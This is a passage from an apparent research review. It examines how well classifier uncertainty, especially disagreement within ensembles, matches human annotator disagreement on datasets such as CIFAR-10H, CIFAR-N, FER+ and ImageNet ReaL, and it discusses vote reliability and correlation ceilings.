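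They also object to the aleatoric half. For the learner that knows nothing, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, but the standard formula returns 0.72. The formula averages over the learner's beliefs, so poor beliefs give a poor estimate. They also don't think the two halves should simply add up to the total. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, adding the halves to get the total leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even for an image type that is in fact a toss-up.

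In their experiments with ensembles of ten networks, ambiguity and disagreement often did not rise together. They reduced the resolution of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in steps. At a tenth of the original resolution, an image has only 3 by 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose, as expected, but mutual information stayed very low and almost flat, even when accuracy collapsed. People would surely disagree about a photograph of nine pixels, so this is evidence that ensemble disagreement does not respond to blur as human disagreement would. However, these results are averages over whole test sets, so we can learn little from them about how mutual information ranks images within one set.

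The result also depends on how one produces the members. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose as the shapes became ambiguous, roughly as expected on the textbook view. They also tried a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws the members from a bell curve around its weights. With this method, almost all of the increase was in disagreement between members. Disagreement would therefore have been a much better guide to the near-squares with the Laplace members than with the ensemble, even though the shapes were equally ambiguous in both cases.

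### Can the two be pulled apart?

De Jong and colleagues test the question in two ways. They train the same kind of model on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. They also shuffle a growing share of the training labels, which should do the reverse. Each estimate should follow its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and be unaffected by the other kind, which they call orthogonality. They argue that researchers have mostly checked consistency. Checking consistency alone isn't enough, because a score that combines both kinds of uncertainty would pass.

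De Jong and colleagues tested four ways of producing multiple predictions on four datasets, and none was fully orthogonal. The aleatoric estimate failed more clearly. It tended to rise as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. The difference may be because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there was less data. Whether it rises or falls, an estimate that changes with the size of the training set reflects more than the ambiguity of the images.

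Their results on ImageNet are more relevant to predictive variance. With an ensemble trained from scratch, mutual information had a correlation of only 0.015 with the amount of label noise, while a variance-based score taken from Smith and Gal had a correlation of 0.635. This fits the p(1 − p)/n argument, under which variance should respond to ambiguity and mutual information should not. The support is only partial, because they report the size of the correlation without its sign and measured it across levels of noise, not across individual images. They acknowledge that success on whole datasets doesn't guarantee success on single images, which are what people vote on.

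Starting from a pretrained network can make epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty harder to separate. De Jong and colleagues trained three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and each uncertainty estimate closely followed the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure, with both correlations above 0.9. Toure and Stephens also found that mutual information and their own score separated the two kinds less well after such transfer. This is a failure for researchers who want a pure epistemic measure, but it might even help in finding ambiguous images, provided that such small differences between copies still rank images reliably.

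Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two estimates are correlated across ImageNet photographs, and took this as a sign that the separation had failed. De Jong and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow. If ambiguous images also tend to be hard for networks to learn, the two kinds of uncertainty are themselves correlated, so good estimates of them will be too. This seems correct to me, and it means that variance could track human disagreement on a given dataset without measuring ambiguity at all. That correlation might disappear on a dataset where the ambiguous images were common and the clear ones rare.

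Larger networks may weaken the signal further. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* cites earlier findings of "epistemic collapse", in which, as networks grow, disagreement disappears and total uncertainty increasingly follows the aleatoric part.

A few studies use annotators' judgments. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) used photographs of faces, each of which ten people had sorted into one of eight emotions. They trained networks on the vote shares, with an extra output for the noise in each class score. On the five test faces with the most divided votes, the aleatoric class probabilities mostly resembled the votes. The epistemic ones varied considerably between methods, and Flipout gave no epistemic uncertainty. Five faces are a very small sample, and networks trained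 on votes should reproduce those votes to some extent.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) makes a stronger claim for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. It uses ensemble variance for epistemic uncertainty and a separately learned term for ambiguity, and reports that the variance tracked prediction errors while the learned term tracked ambiguity in the input. On SST-2, a text dataset with no record of annotator disagreement, the ambiguity term was negatively related to errors. The paper attributes this to the missing record, which left the term with no known ambiguity to match.

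## How is human ambiguity measured, and how reliable is the measure?

Comparing classifiers with human judgment requires one of the few datasets that record several people's answers for each image. These datasets differ in how many people answered and what task they were given, and both affect which images look ambiguous.

### Collecting the votes

Peterson and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H, the set of votes on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, from 2,571 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person sorted 200 photographs, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. They were told to answer quickly and accurately but had no time limit. They took about 15 minutes on average, or four to five seconds per picture, and earned $1.50. Every 20 trials, an obvious picture served as an attention check, and the researchers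 removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per photograph, with a range of 47 to 63.

Peterson and colleagues chose small, blurry pictures. They reasoned that people make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different things that a modest number of answers would show almost no variation. CIFAR-10 also contains more borderline examples than datasets whose makers picked good specimens of each class. With about 51 votes per image, CIFAR-10H can distinguish a photograph that splits people 60 to 40 from one that splits them 90 to 10. But it is weak evidence of how often people disagree about photographs of normal quality, and it doesn't cover CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

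Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labels for the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They called the resulting datasets CIFAR-N. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 image. Workers earned $0.03 per ten CIFAR-10 images, plus bonuses for labelling many. Because the researchers wanted to study realistic labelling errors, they rejected workers only for answering in a fixed pattern, not for wrong answers. About 18% of the individual CIFAR-10 labels contradicted the original class, and all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images. Three votes are a very coarse measure of ambiguity, because they can only be unanimous, split two to one, or all different. The single CIFAR-100 labels can show which classes people confuse, but not which images they would disagree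 about.

FER+ consists of 48-by-48-pixel greyscale photographs of faces, which people sorted into eight expressions such as happiness, fear and contempt. According to Singh and Pakrashi, each of its roughly 35,700 images, including the training images, has between 3 and 10 votes. The average vote entropy, on a scale from 0 (a unanimous vote) to 1 (an even spread over all classes), was 0.247 on the FER+ test images and 0.075 on CIFAR-10H. The votes record the expression people see in a face, which may not be what the person in the photograph felt.

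*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) took candidate labels from several classifiers and showed each ImageNet photograph to five raters with up to eight candidates. For each candidate, a rater answered "yes" or "no" if 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. The resulting labels are called ReaL. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) later turned the individual ratings into a distribution over classes for each image, called ImageNet ReaL-H.

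Turning such answers into a distribution can make agreement look like disagreement. If all five raters say yes to both "desk" and "computer keyboard", they agree completely, but dividing their answers between the two classes would make the photograph look evenly disputed. Beyer and colleagues also skipped every photograph on which the classifiers all agreed with the original label, so raters saw only 24,889 of the 50,000. An ensemble would probably show little disagreement on the skipped photographs, and ReaL can't be used to check whether people would dispute any of them.

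ImageNet-16H uses ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, with varying amounts of noise added. Because the researchers control the noise, they can attribute the extra disagreement on the noisier versions to image quality, which is hard to do with ordinary photographs. The design is less informative about disagreement that has other causes.

### Why people disagree

A 60/40 vote has the same entropy whatever caused the disagreement. In CIFAR-10H, low resolution is an obvious cause. Labels can also cause disagreement that a sharper picture would not resolve. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" and for "laptop" and "notebook", pairs that Beyer and colleagues consider essentially duplicates. Even classes that aren't duplicates can overlap in people's minds. Wei and colleagues found that workers swapped "truck" and "automobile" about 25% to 30% of the time, far more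 than other pairs. The workers also favoured some classes over similar ones, such as "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer".

Many photographs contain several objects, each with its own class. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the ImageNet validation photographs and found that 33.3% need more than one label, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the photographs show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. If people may give only one label to a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, their answers can differ even though everyone sees all three objects.

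Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited labels to objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. Annotators can disagree about such conventions even when they see the object clearly.

Other disputes come from missing knowledge. One photograph had the label "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to anyone but an expert. The team confirmed the correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. Voters who can't tell the snakes apart might split between the two names or all choose the wrong one.

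Finally, voters sometimes click the wrong label by accident. If every photograph in a test set were perfectly clear but each voter slipped 2% of the time, the chance that all 51 voters chose the right label would be 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, so about 64% of the photographs would have at least one dissenting vote. Singh and Pakrashi counted 64% of the CIFAR-10H photographs as disputed by the same standard. On some photographs the votes divide far more evenly than slips could produce, so slips don't explain all the dissent. But a single dissenting vote out of 51 is very weak evidence that an image is ambiguous.

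More votes make it easier to distinguish careless mistakes from real disagreement, but they don't remove a misunderstanding or convention that most voters share. Volkov and colleagues make the same criticism of majority voting.

### Doubt within one person

A person's choice of label doesn't show how sure they were. Suppose ten people have to say whether a picture shows a wedding. For one picture, they all think the chance is 50% and guess. For another, five are certain that it does and five are certain that it doesn't. Both pictures will get roughly even votes, even though people were unsure only about the first.

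The law of total variance applies to people as well as to ensembles. If each person's answer is a random draw from that person's own probabilities, the variance of the votes is the average variance within people plus the variance between people's probabilities. A vote count measures the total, so its natural counterpart in a model is predictive entropy rather than predictive variance.

Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, asked people directly how unsure they were. Their dataset, SQUID-E, has 12,000 frames from YouTube videos of events such as weddings, parades and protests. They used video because photographers usually choose still pictures that show clearly what is happening, while a random frame may not. For 1,800 of the frames, six people each moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how confident they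 were that the video showed a given event. Raters were supposed to choose 0% only if the frame's contents could not occur together at such an event, and 100% only if they could not occur together anywhere else.

The rank correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.673. Five months later, Sanders and colleagues had five of the most active annotators rescore 60 frames each, drawn at random from those they had already rated. The mean correlation between their new and old ratings was 0.788.

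People's ratings differ from each other's partly because each person's own ratings vary when repeated. Agreement between two people falls short of perfect by 0.327, and agreement between one person's original and repeated ratings falls short by 0.212. On this rough accounting, about two thirds of the apparent disagreement between people would be inconsistency within them. Sanders and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in what people looked at, how they turned a feeling of doubt into a percentage, and what they knew. For example, someone who had seen news footage of a Japanese princess's wedding would recognise a frame from it. The split is uncertain because it comes from five people, all of whom had passed a test of careful annotation.

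The average of the six ratings measures how likely people think the event is, and the spread measures how much they differ, but Sanders and colleagues warn that six judgments are too few to capture the whole distribution for an image. They suggest separating out the frames that annotators agree in rating near 50%. On those frames each annotator is unsure, which would be hard to detect from yes-or-no votes.

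### When agreement hides doubt

People who are unsure don't always guess at random. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) wanted soft labels for 1,256 radio images of galaxies. The two main classes in the usual scheme are FRI galaxies, which have diffuse lobes that fade with distance from the centre, and FRII galaxies, which have well-defined lobes with bright spots. A few hybrids look like FRI on one side and FRII on the other. The team sent the images to 14 radio astronomers, and eight replied, giving 4,641 labels in total. With the original catalogue counted as one more annotator, each image had an average of 4.7 labels.

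Several of the astronomers said that they chose FRII by default when an image was too coarse to show the galaxy's shape. This was reasonable, because at the greatest distances telescopes detect only the brightest sources, which are more often FRII, and a small double blob without visible tails also looks more like an FRII. If eight astronomers each think that FRII has a 70% chance of being right, and each gives the likelier answer, the vote is unanimous even though all of them are unsure. Walls and colleagues conclude that faint and noisy sources often got unanimous labels that did not reflect the astronomers' doubt. Average vote entropy was lower for galaxies with an FRII majority (0.25) than for those with an FRI majority (0.40), as one would expect if unsure astronomers chose FRII.

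The researchers couldn't check how many of these labels were wrong, because nobody can look up a galaxy's true class. The astronomers' accounts are still good evidence that low vote entropy doesn't always mean a clear image. Annotators can all be in doubt and still choose the same label, which is the reverse of the wedding example. A classifier that gave such a galaxy even odds would count as a mismatch with the human votes, although it might describe the astronomers' doubt well.

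Walls and colleagues recommend asking annotators to report their confidence along with each label. The makers of the original catalogue had similarly marked 404 of the 1,256 galaxies as uncertain. According to Walls and colleagues, an earlier study found that this mark correlates with the variance of a Bayesian network.

### How few votes distort the score

Even if votes are a valid measure of ambiguity, a small number of them gives an unreliable estimate. Entropy calculated from a few votes is too low on average, because a small sample often misses the less popular answers. The table shows this effect for two hypothetical images, one that would split a very large crowd 60 to 40 and another that would split it 95 to 5.

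| Votes per image | Average entropy, 60/40 image | Average entropy, 95/5 image | Chance of a unanimous vote on the 95/5 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 bits | 0.13 bits | 86% |
| 10 | 0.89 bits | 0.21 bits | 60% |
| 51 | 0.96 bits | 0.27 bits | 7% |
| No limit | 0.97 bits | 0.29 bits | 0% |

In FER+, where the number of votes per image varies from 3 to 10, an image with few votes tends to look clearer than an equally ambiguous one with many. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) describes a way to correct this bias by drawing the same number of votes at random for every image before computing entropy. In that study, the researchers drew 20 votes per image, the fewest that any image had, and repeated the draw ten times. This makes the scores comparable but discards votes. The bias also affects comparisons between datasets. Average entropy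 is higher on FER+ than on CIFAR-10H, and the true difference is probably even larger because FER+ has fewer votes per image.

Having few votes per image also produces ties. People were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images and 28.0% of the FER+ test images, so these images tie for the lowest ambiguity in their dataset. If a share t of the images is tied and the rest are ranked perfectly, the highest possible rank correlation with an untied score is √(1 − t³). For CIFAR-10H this is 0.98, so ties among unanimous images have little effect. Ties matter more in CIFAR-10N, the CIFAR-10 part of CIFAR-N, which has three votes per image. Nearly every image there is either unanimous or split two to one, which limits the correlation to about 0.85. Ties in the model's score have the same effect. Singh and Pakrashi's eight classifiers all chose the same class on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, so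 the rank correlation between their vote entropy and any other score could hardly exceed 0.65.

Chance distorts the ranking of nearly clear images more than ties do. If 2% of people would mislabel one photograph and 4% would mislabel another, then with 51 votes each, the first gets fewer dissenting votes only about 61% of the time. Otherwise the two are tied or in the wrong order. Rank correlation gives these small differences as much weight as any others, and most CIFAR-10H images have little dissent.

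### The ceiling on a correlation

The usual summary of this noise is the reliability of the votes, the correlation one would expect between the scores from two separate groups of voters of the same size. To estimate it, researchers can divide each image's voters into two random halves, score the images with each half, and correlate the results. This gives the reliability of half the votes, from which a standard formula predicts the figure for all of them. If r is the reliability of one vote, then

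reliability of n votes = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Noise in the votes adds spread to the human score that has nothing to do with the model's score. It leaves the covariance of the two scores unchanged but increases the standard deviation that the correlation divides by. As a result,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the votes)

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.46 and the votes have a reliability of 0.6. Dividing 0.46 by the square root of 0.6, which is about 0.77, gives a correlation with noise-free votes of about 0.59. Even a perfect score would not be expected to correlate above 0.77 with these votes. The 0.6 is an assumption, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on it. With a reliability of 0.9 it would be 0.48, and with 0.3 it would be 0.84.

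The totals that Wei and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of reliability for CIFAR-10N. If errors fell on images at random, two workers would both mislabel the same image about 3.1% of the time. Assuming that the workers answered independently, the real figure is between 4.4% and 5.5%, based on the shares of images with unanimous labels, with at least one wrong label and with a wrong majority label. The errors of two workers therefore have a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.16. By the formula above, the number of errors among three votes has a reliability between 0.23 and 0.37, so even a perfect measure of ambiguity would correlate with it at no more than about 0.6.

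If 51 such workers had labelled each image, the reliability would be between 0.83 and 0.91, and correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.46 only to about 0.48 or 0.50. CIFAR-10H had different images and more careful screening, so this estimate can't replace a split-half test. The estimate also concerns the number of errors, and ranks may be less reliable because so many images are nearly clear. Still, noise in the votes seems unlikely to explain a weak Pearson correlation on CIFAR-10H, and much more likely to explain one on CIFAR-10N. Singh and Pakrashi report their correlations without this correction.

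The model's score can be noisy too, which further multiplies the observed correlation by the square root of that score's reliability. For a variance computed from five networks, this noise could lower the correlation as much as noise in the votes does. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to the true score. This is not quite right for entropy, because unanimous votes give an entropy of zero, which can be too low but never too high.

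The correction deals only with chance. If a second group of astronomers had labelled the same galaxies and also chosen FRII whenever they were unsure, the two sets of votes would have matched closely. Reliability would therefore have been high, even though neither set would have shown which galaxies the astronomers were unsure about.

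## How closely do the two coincide on photographs and faces?

Classifiers tend to be less certain about the images that divide people, but the tendency is weak on ordinary photographs and moderate on faces. Most published rank correlations between a classifier's uncertainty and the entropy of human votes are between 0.2 and 0.5 for photographs and between 0.4 and 0.7 for faces. Many of these correlations measure the classifier's uncertainty by the entropy or confidence of its prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about predictive variance.

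Suppose someone picks the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, hoping to find the 10% that people disagree about most. Random picks would be right 10% of the time. If both scores followed bell curves after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.24 would raise that to about 19%, 0.4 to about 28%, and 0.6 to about 40%. Real scores may behave differently at the extremes, but at a correlation of 0.4 this method would miss most of the disputed images.

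### The experiments

Mucsányi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet. The methods included dropout, five-network ensembles, networks with an extra output that predicts whether the answer is right, and scores for how far an image lies from the training data. They trained each method with five random seeds on one label per image. They computed the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty score and the entropy of the human votes, which came from CIFAR-10H for CIFAR-10 and from ReaL for ImageNet.

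Mendes and colleagues expected to find a strong correlation. They tested six methods with ten seeds each on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H. For ImageNet-16H, they trained a network on the original photographs and tested it on the versions with added noise. They measured the uncertainty of both people and networks with predictive entropy, reasoning that both entropies mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their "ensemble" result therefore does not isolate disagreement between the members.

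They also split the CIFAR images at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. CIFAR-10H has only 10,000 photographs, so that would leave 8,000 for training, less than a sixth of the usual number. A network trained on so few is probably unsure about many photographs that people find easy, which would weaken any match between its uncertainty and people's.

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained networks (three ResNets, three EfficientNets and two MobileNets) for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and FER+ images, which they enlarged to the networks' input size. Each training image had one hard label, which was the majority vote for FER+ and the original label for CIFAR-10. Their scores include the entropy of each network's prediction and several measures of disagreement among the eight networks.

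### Overall uncertainty against the votes

On ImageNet, almost all the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested had a rank correlation with vote entropy between 0.37 and 0.46. An ordinary network did better than some of the specialised methods. One exception, the Mahalanobis score, had no correlation with the votes. This score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. Mucsányi and colleagues consider the lack of correlation a strength, since it suggests the score responds to unfamiliarity but not to ambiguity.

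The upper end of that range is somewhat optimistic because it reflects the best of up to fourteen scores for each method that makes several predictions. Someone who chose one score in advance could do worse. The multi-headed network lost its advantage over an ordinary network on ImageNet when it used the scores that theory recommends instead of its best ones. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than the ordinary network with those scores, and sometimes did worse.

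The ReaL raters never saw the photographs on which Beyer and colleagues' classifiers all agreed with the original label. If an analysis counts those photographs as undisputed, some of the correlation arises because the classifiers' predictions determined which images could show disagreement. Leaving them out removes many of the clearest photographs and probably makes the correlation lower than it would be on the full collection.

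Success on CIFAR-10H did not predict success on ImageNet. When all combinations of methods and scores were ranked by how well they matched human votes, the rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of only 0.084. On CIFAR-10H, the best method on average was the extra output that predicts whether the network's answer is correct. Two other methods near the top there had done worse than the ordinary network on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the two datasets disagree partly because researchers collected their votes differently.

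The same networks were much better at detecting their own mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best methods separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of about 0.95.

Mendes and colleagues found Pearson correlations between 0.21 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10H for five of their six methods, and between 0.30 and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H. Ensembles did about as well as dropout (0.21 and 0.22 on CIFAR-10H, 0.35 and 0.34 on ImageNet-16H). The sixth method, DEUP, which is designed to predict epistemic uncertainty directly, reached only 0.06 on CIFAR-10H and 0.02 on ImageNet-16H.

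They conclude that there is no significant correlation between human and model uncertainty, but the correlations they measured on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H were statistically significant, though weak.

They also computed correlations separately for easy images (both the people's combined answer and the network's are right), medium ones (only the network is wrong) and difficult ones (the people's combined answer is wrong). For dropout on ImageNet-16H, the correlations were 0.22, 0.08 and 0.29, all below the overall 0.34. So part of the overall correlation must come from differences between the groups, with people and networks both less certain on harder images. The added noise probably contributes to this, because heavier noise makes an image harder for both. Within the medium group on CIFAR-10H, no method's correlation exceeded 0.05, so when a network misclassified a photograph that people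 classified correctly, its uncertainty was almost useless for predicting how much those people had disagreed.

The CIFAR-10N result is puzzling. All six correlations were between 0.002 and 0.006, and none was statistically significant. Having fewer votes per image lowers a correlation, but with the rough reliabilities estimated earlier for three votes and for 51, a correlation of 0.22 on CIFAR-10H should still be between 0.12 and 0.14 on CIFAR-10N. Chance would rarely move a correlation by more than 0.02 with 10,000 photographs, which is a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

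Mendes and colleagues also report four to six votes per image in CIFAR-N, but Wei and colleagues collected at most three, so it is unclear what the networks' uncertainty was compared with. Until someone repeats the test, the near-zero correlations are poor evidence that uncertainty and human disagreement are unrelated.

For single networks, Singh and Pakrashi found rank correlations between predictive entropy and vote entropy of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Top-class confidence gave almost the same correlations with the sign reversed. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation varied with architecture, from 0.24 to 0.28 for the three ResNets and from 0.33 to 0.35 for the other five networks.

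### Disagreement between networks

It is unclear whether predictive variance would match the votes as well as entropy does. Average member entropy and mutual information may not match them equally well, even though the two scores are closely correlated on ImageNet (0.78 to 0.99 in tests by Mucsányi and colleagues). If one score has a correlation of 0.42 with the votes and 0.98 with a second score, the second score's correlation with the votes can be anything from 0.23 to 0.59. If the two scores have a correlation of only 0.78, the second could even be negatively correlated with the votes.

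Mucsányi and colleagues also compared disagreement with the votes directly, measuring disagreement as the members' average divergence from a central prediction. This measure is closely related to mutual information and more loosely to variance. Its rank correlation with vote entropy was positive, reaching at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10H. The 0.39 came from SWAG, a method that saves a network's weights at intervals late in training, fits a bell curve to them and draws new networks from it; ensembles and dropout did no better on that dataset.

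Mucsányi and colleagues wanted to know how far the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated, and they took these correlations between disagreement and human votes as a limit on that separation. The same correlations make disagreement useful to someone searching for disputed images. Mucsányi and colleagues also note that mutual information matched the ImageNet votes notably well, contrary to the common claim that epistemic scores are of no use on familiar kinds of image.

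*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an ensemble trained on hard labels, using face images from the FER+ test set. The ensemble's epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.586 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.657 for its aleatoric score. The confidence intervals did not overlap, so the aleatoric score's correlation was reliably higher, though not by much.

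The table shows how human disagreement correlates with overall or within-network uncertainty, and with disagreement between networks. All numbers are rank correlations. Singh and Pakrashi measured disagreement between networks in several ways. The table includes two of these, the networks' vote entropy and between-family divergence, which is how far apart the average predictions of the three network families are.

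| Images | Source | Overall or within-network uncertainty | Disagreement between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mucsányi and colleagues | 0.37 to 0.46 for most methods, using the best score | at most 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10H | Singh and Pakrashi | 0.363 | 0.315 (vote entropy), 0.174 (between families) |
| FER+ | Singh and Pakrashi | 0.572 | 0.421 (vote entropy), 0.471 (between families) |
| FER+ | *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* | 0.657 | 0.586 |

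In Singh and Pakrashi's rows, the third column is the average of the eight networks' entropies, which is the usual aleatoric estimate. It tracks human ambiguity better than both measures of disagreement on both datasets, as the textbook view predicts. However, the strict form of that view also predicts that disagreement is unrelated to ambiguity, and in the table the two are related.

The weakest figure, 0.174, comes from comparing families of architectures, and there is some reason to think that a standard ensemble would do better. Singh and Pakrashi computed the ratio of disagreement between families to disagreement within them. This ratio fell as human disagreement rose, with correlations of -0.184 on CIFAR-10H and -0.314 on FER+. So on images that people disputed, differences within families made up a larger share of the networks' disagreement. This evidence is weak, because a ratio of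 two numbers close to zero is unstable. Singh and Pakrashi leave dropout and deep-ensemble disagreement to future work, so their paper does not directly test predictive variance as most researchers compute it.

When disagreement does match the votes, the cause is also unclear. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, ImageNet contains fewer images of the ambiguous kinds than of the clear ones, so networks get less training on them. In the p(1 − p)/n formula, ambiguous images would then have a larger numerator and a smaller denominator. Part of the 0.45 may therefore be due to the rarity of these images rather than their ambiguity.

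### How many disputed images do the models miss?

Singh and Pakrashi claim that models miss human ambiguity on half of the CIFAR-10H photographs. They base this on the 5,044 of 10,000 photographs on which people disagreed but the networks did not. A single dissenting voter or network counts as disagreement. On FER+, people disagreed but the networks did not on 1,195 of 3,572 images (33.5%).

Their counts can also answer the reverse question of how often people split when the networks do.

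| Share of images | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People split, among all images | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| People split, where the networks split | 84.5% | 88.1% |
| People split, where the networks agreed | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| Networks split, where people split | 21.6% | 53.5% |
| Networks split, where people agreed | 7.2% | 18.6% |

The eight networks split on 1,646 of the CIFAR-10H photographs, and people had also split on 1,391 (84.5%) of those. A split among the networks is therefore decent evidence that people disagree, though weaker than the 84.5% suggests, because people had split on 64.4% of all the photographs. Agreement among the networks is hardly any evidence that people agree, since the networks split on only 1,391 of the 6,435 photographs that people had split on.

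Singh and Pakrashi write that unanimity among the networks is uninformative about ambiguity. That is nearly true on CIFAR-10H, where the chance of human disagreement falls only from 64.4% to 60.4% when all eight networks agree. But a split is informative, since on both datasets the networks were about three times as likely to split when people had split as when people had agreed. As a yes-or-no test for disputed images, a split has an AUC of 0.57 on CIFAR-10H and 0.67 on FER+. Both are low, mainly because the test treats all the images on which the networks agree as equally clear.

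The figure of 50.4% is much less striking given how often each side splits. The networks agreed on 8,354 photographs and people on only 3,565. Even if the networks had agreed on every photograph that people agreed on, they would also have agreed on 8,354 − 3,565 = 4,789 that people split on, so the figure could not have been lower than 47.9%. If the two kinds of split had been unrelated, the expected figure would have been 53.8%, so a result of about "half the images" was almost inevitable.

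On FER+, the observed figure was 33.5%, where the best possible match would have given 28.2% and no relation would have given 40.5%. On both datasets, the observed figure lies about 57% of the way from no relation to the best possible match, so by this measure the networks matched people no better on faces than on photographs. The headline figures differ because the networks split on 43.7% of the faces but only 16.5% of the photographs.

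Counting a single dissenter as a split also counts careless mistakes. If every photograph were perfectly clear and voters slipped 2% of the time, there would be about as many splits as CIFAR-10H contains. If those slips were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the average vote entropy would be about 0.042 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with the observed 0.075. The true contribution of slips must be smaller, because some photographs are ambiguous and never get a unanimous vote. But careless clicks could still account for a large part of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H, and no classifier should be expected to predict them.

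The match can look much better when the definition of a disputed image is stricter. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, the aleatoric score had an AUC of 0.836 when the half of the FER+ images with the highest vote entropy counted as disputed, and 0.931 when only the top fifth did. Faces with strongly divided votes were much easier to detect than those with slight disagreement.

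On CIFAR-10H, Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods by their rank correlation with vote entropy and by their AUC for separating unanimous photographs from all others. Both measures ranked the methods in the same order, except for dropout. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that most of the correlation may come from separating unanimous photographs from disputed ones, with little success at ordering the disputed ones. If so, the correlations depend heavily on the noisiest part of the votes, because one or two mistaken votes often decide whether a photograph is unanimous.

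### What a confidence threshold leaves behind

Many systems act automatically when confidence is above a threshold, so Singh and Pakrashi looked at images for which the networks' top-class confidence averaged more than 0.95. These made up 84.0% of CIFAR-10H and 49.1% of FER+. The networks' predictions almost never conflicted on these images, but the average entropy of people's votes was 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and 0.156 on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that confidence is above the threshold for most images people found ambiguous.

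The averages below the threshold are unreported, but they can be calculated from the totals. In CIFAR-10H, the overall average is 0.075, and the 84% of photographs above the threshold average 0.057. The remaining 16% must therefore average about 0.17, three times as much. For FER+, the same calculation gives about 0.33 below the threshold, a little more than twice the 0.156 above it.

The threshold separates images with more human disagreement from images with less. The human disagreement that remains above it on CIFAR-10H, 0.057, is not far from the 0.042 that people clicking the wrong button could produce alone, so many of the confident predictions may be on photographs that nobody finds ambiguous. Comparing it with the networks' own vote entropy above the threshold, 0.009, is not very informative, because the networks' votes don't include this kind of error.

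Singh and Pakrashi's conclusion fits CIFAR-10H better than FER+. About 64% of the vote entropy in CIFAR-10H comes from photographs above the 0.95 threshold, simply because there are so many of them. On FER+, the share is only 31%. A system that acted automatically above the threshold and sent the rest to people would pass on more than two thirds of the measured disagreement about faces, but it would also send people half of the images. An average also can't rule out a few badly disputed photographs above the threshold. In Singh and Pakrashi's plots, the CIFAR-10H photographs on which all eight networks agreed span the full range of human disagreement.

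### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because Mendes and colleagues used Pearson correlation and Singh and Pakrashi used rank correlation. These two measures can give considerably different values here, because vote entropy and predictive entropy are both close to zero on most CIFAR-10 photographs and much larger on a few. Singh and Pakrashi's 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H may describe much the same relationship as Mendes and colleagues' 0.21 to 0.24, although the networks were also trained very differently.

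Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the higher correlations on faces are related to the training labels, which came from majority votes in FER+ but not in CIFAR-10. They may be, but the datasets also differ in their subject, their number of votes and how often people disagree. Two datasets are not enough to tell which difference matters.

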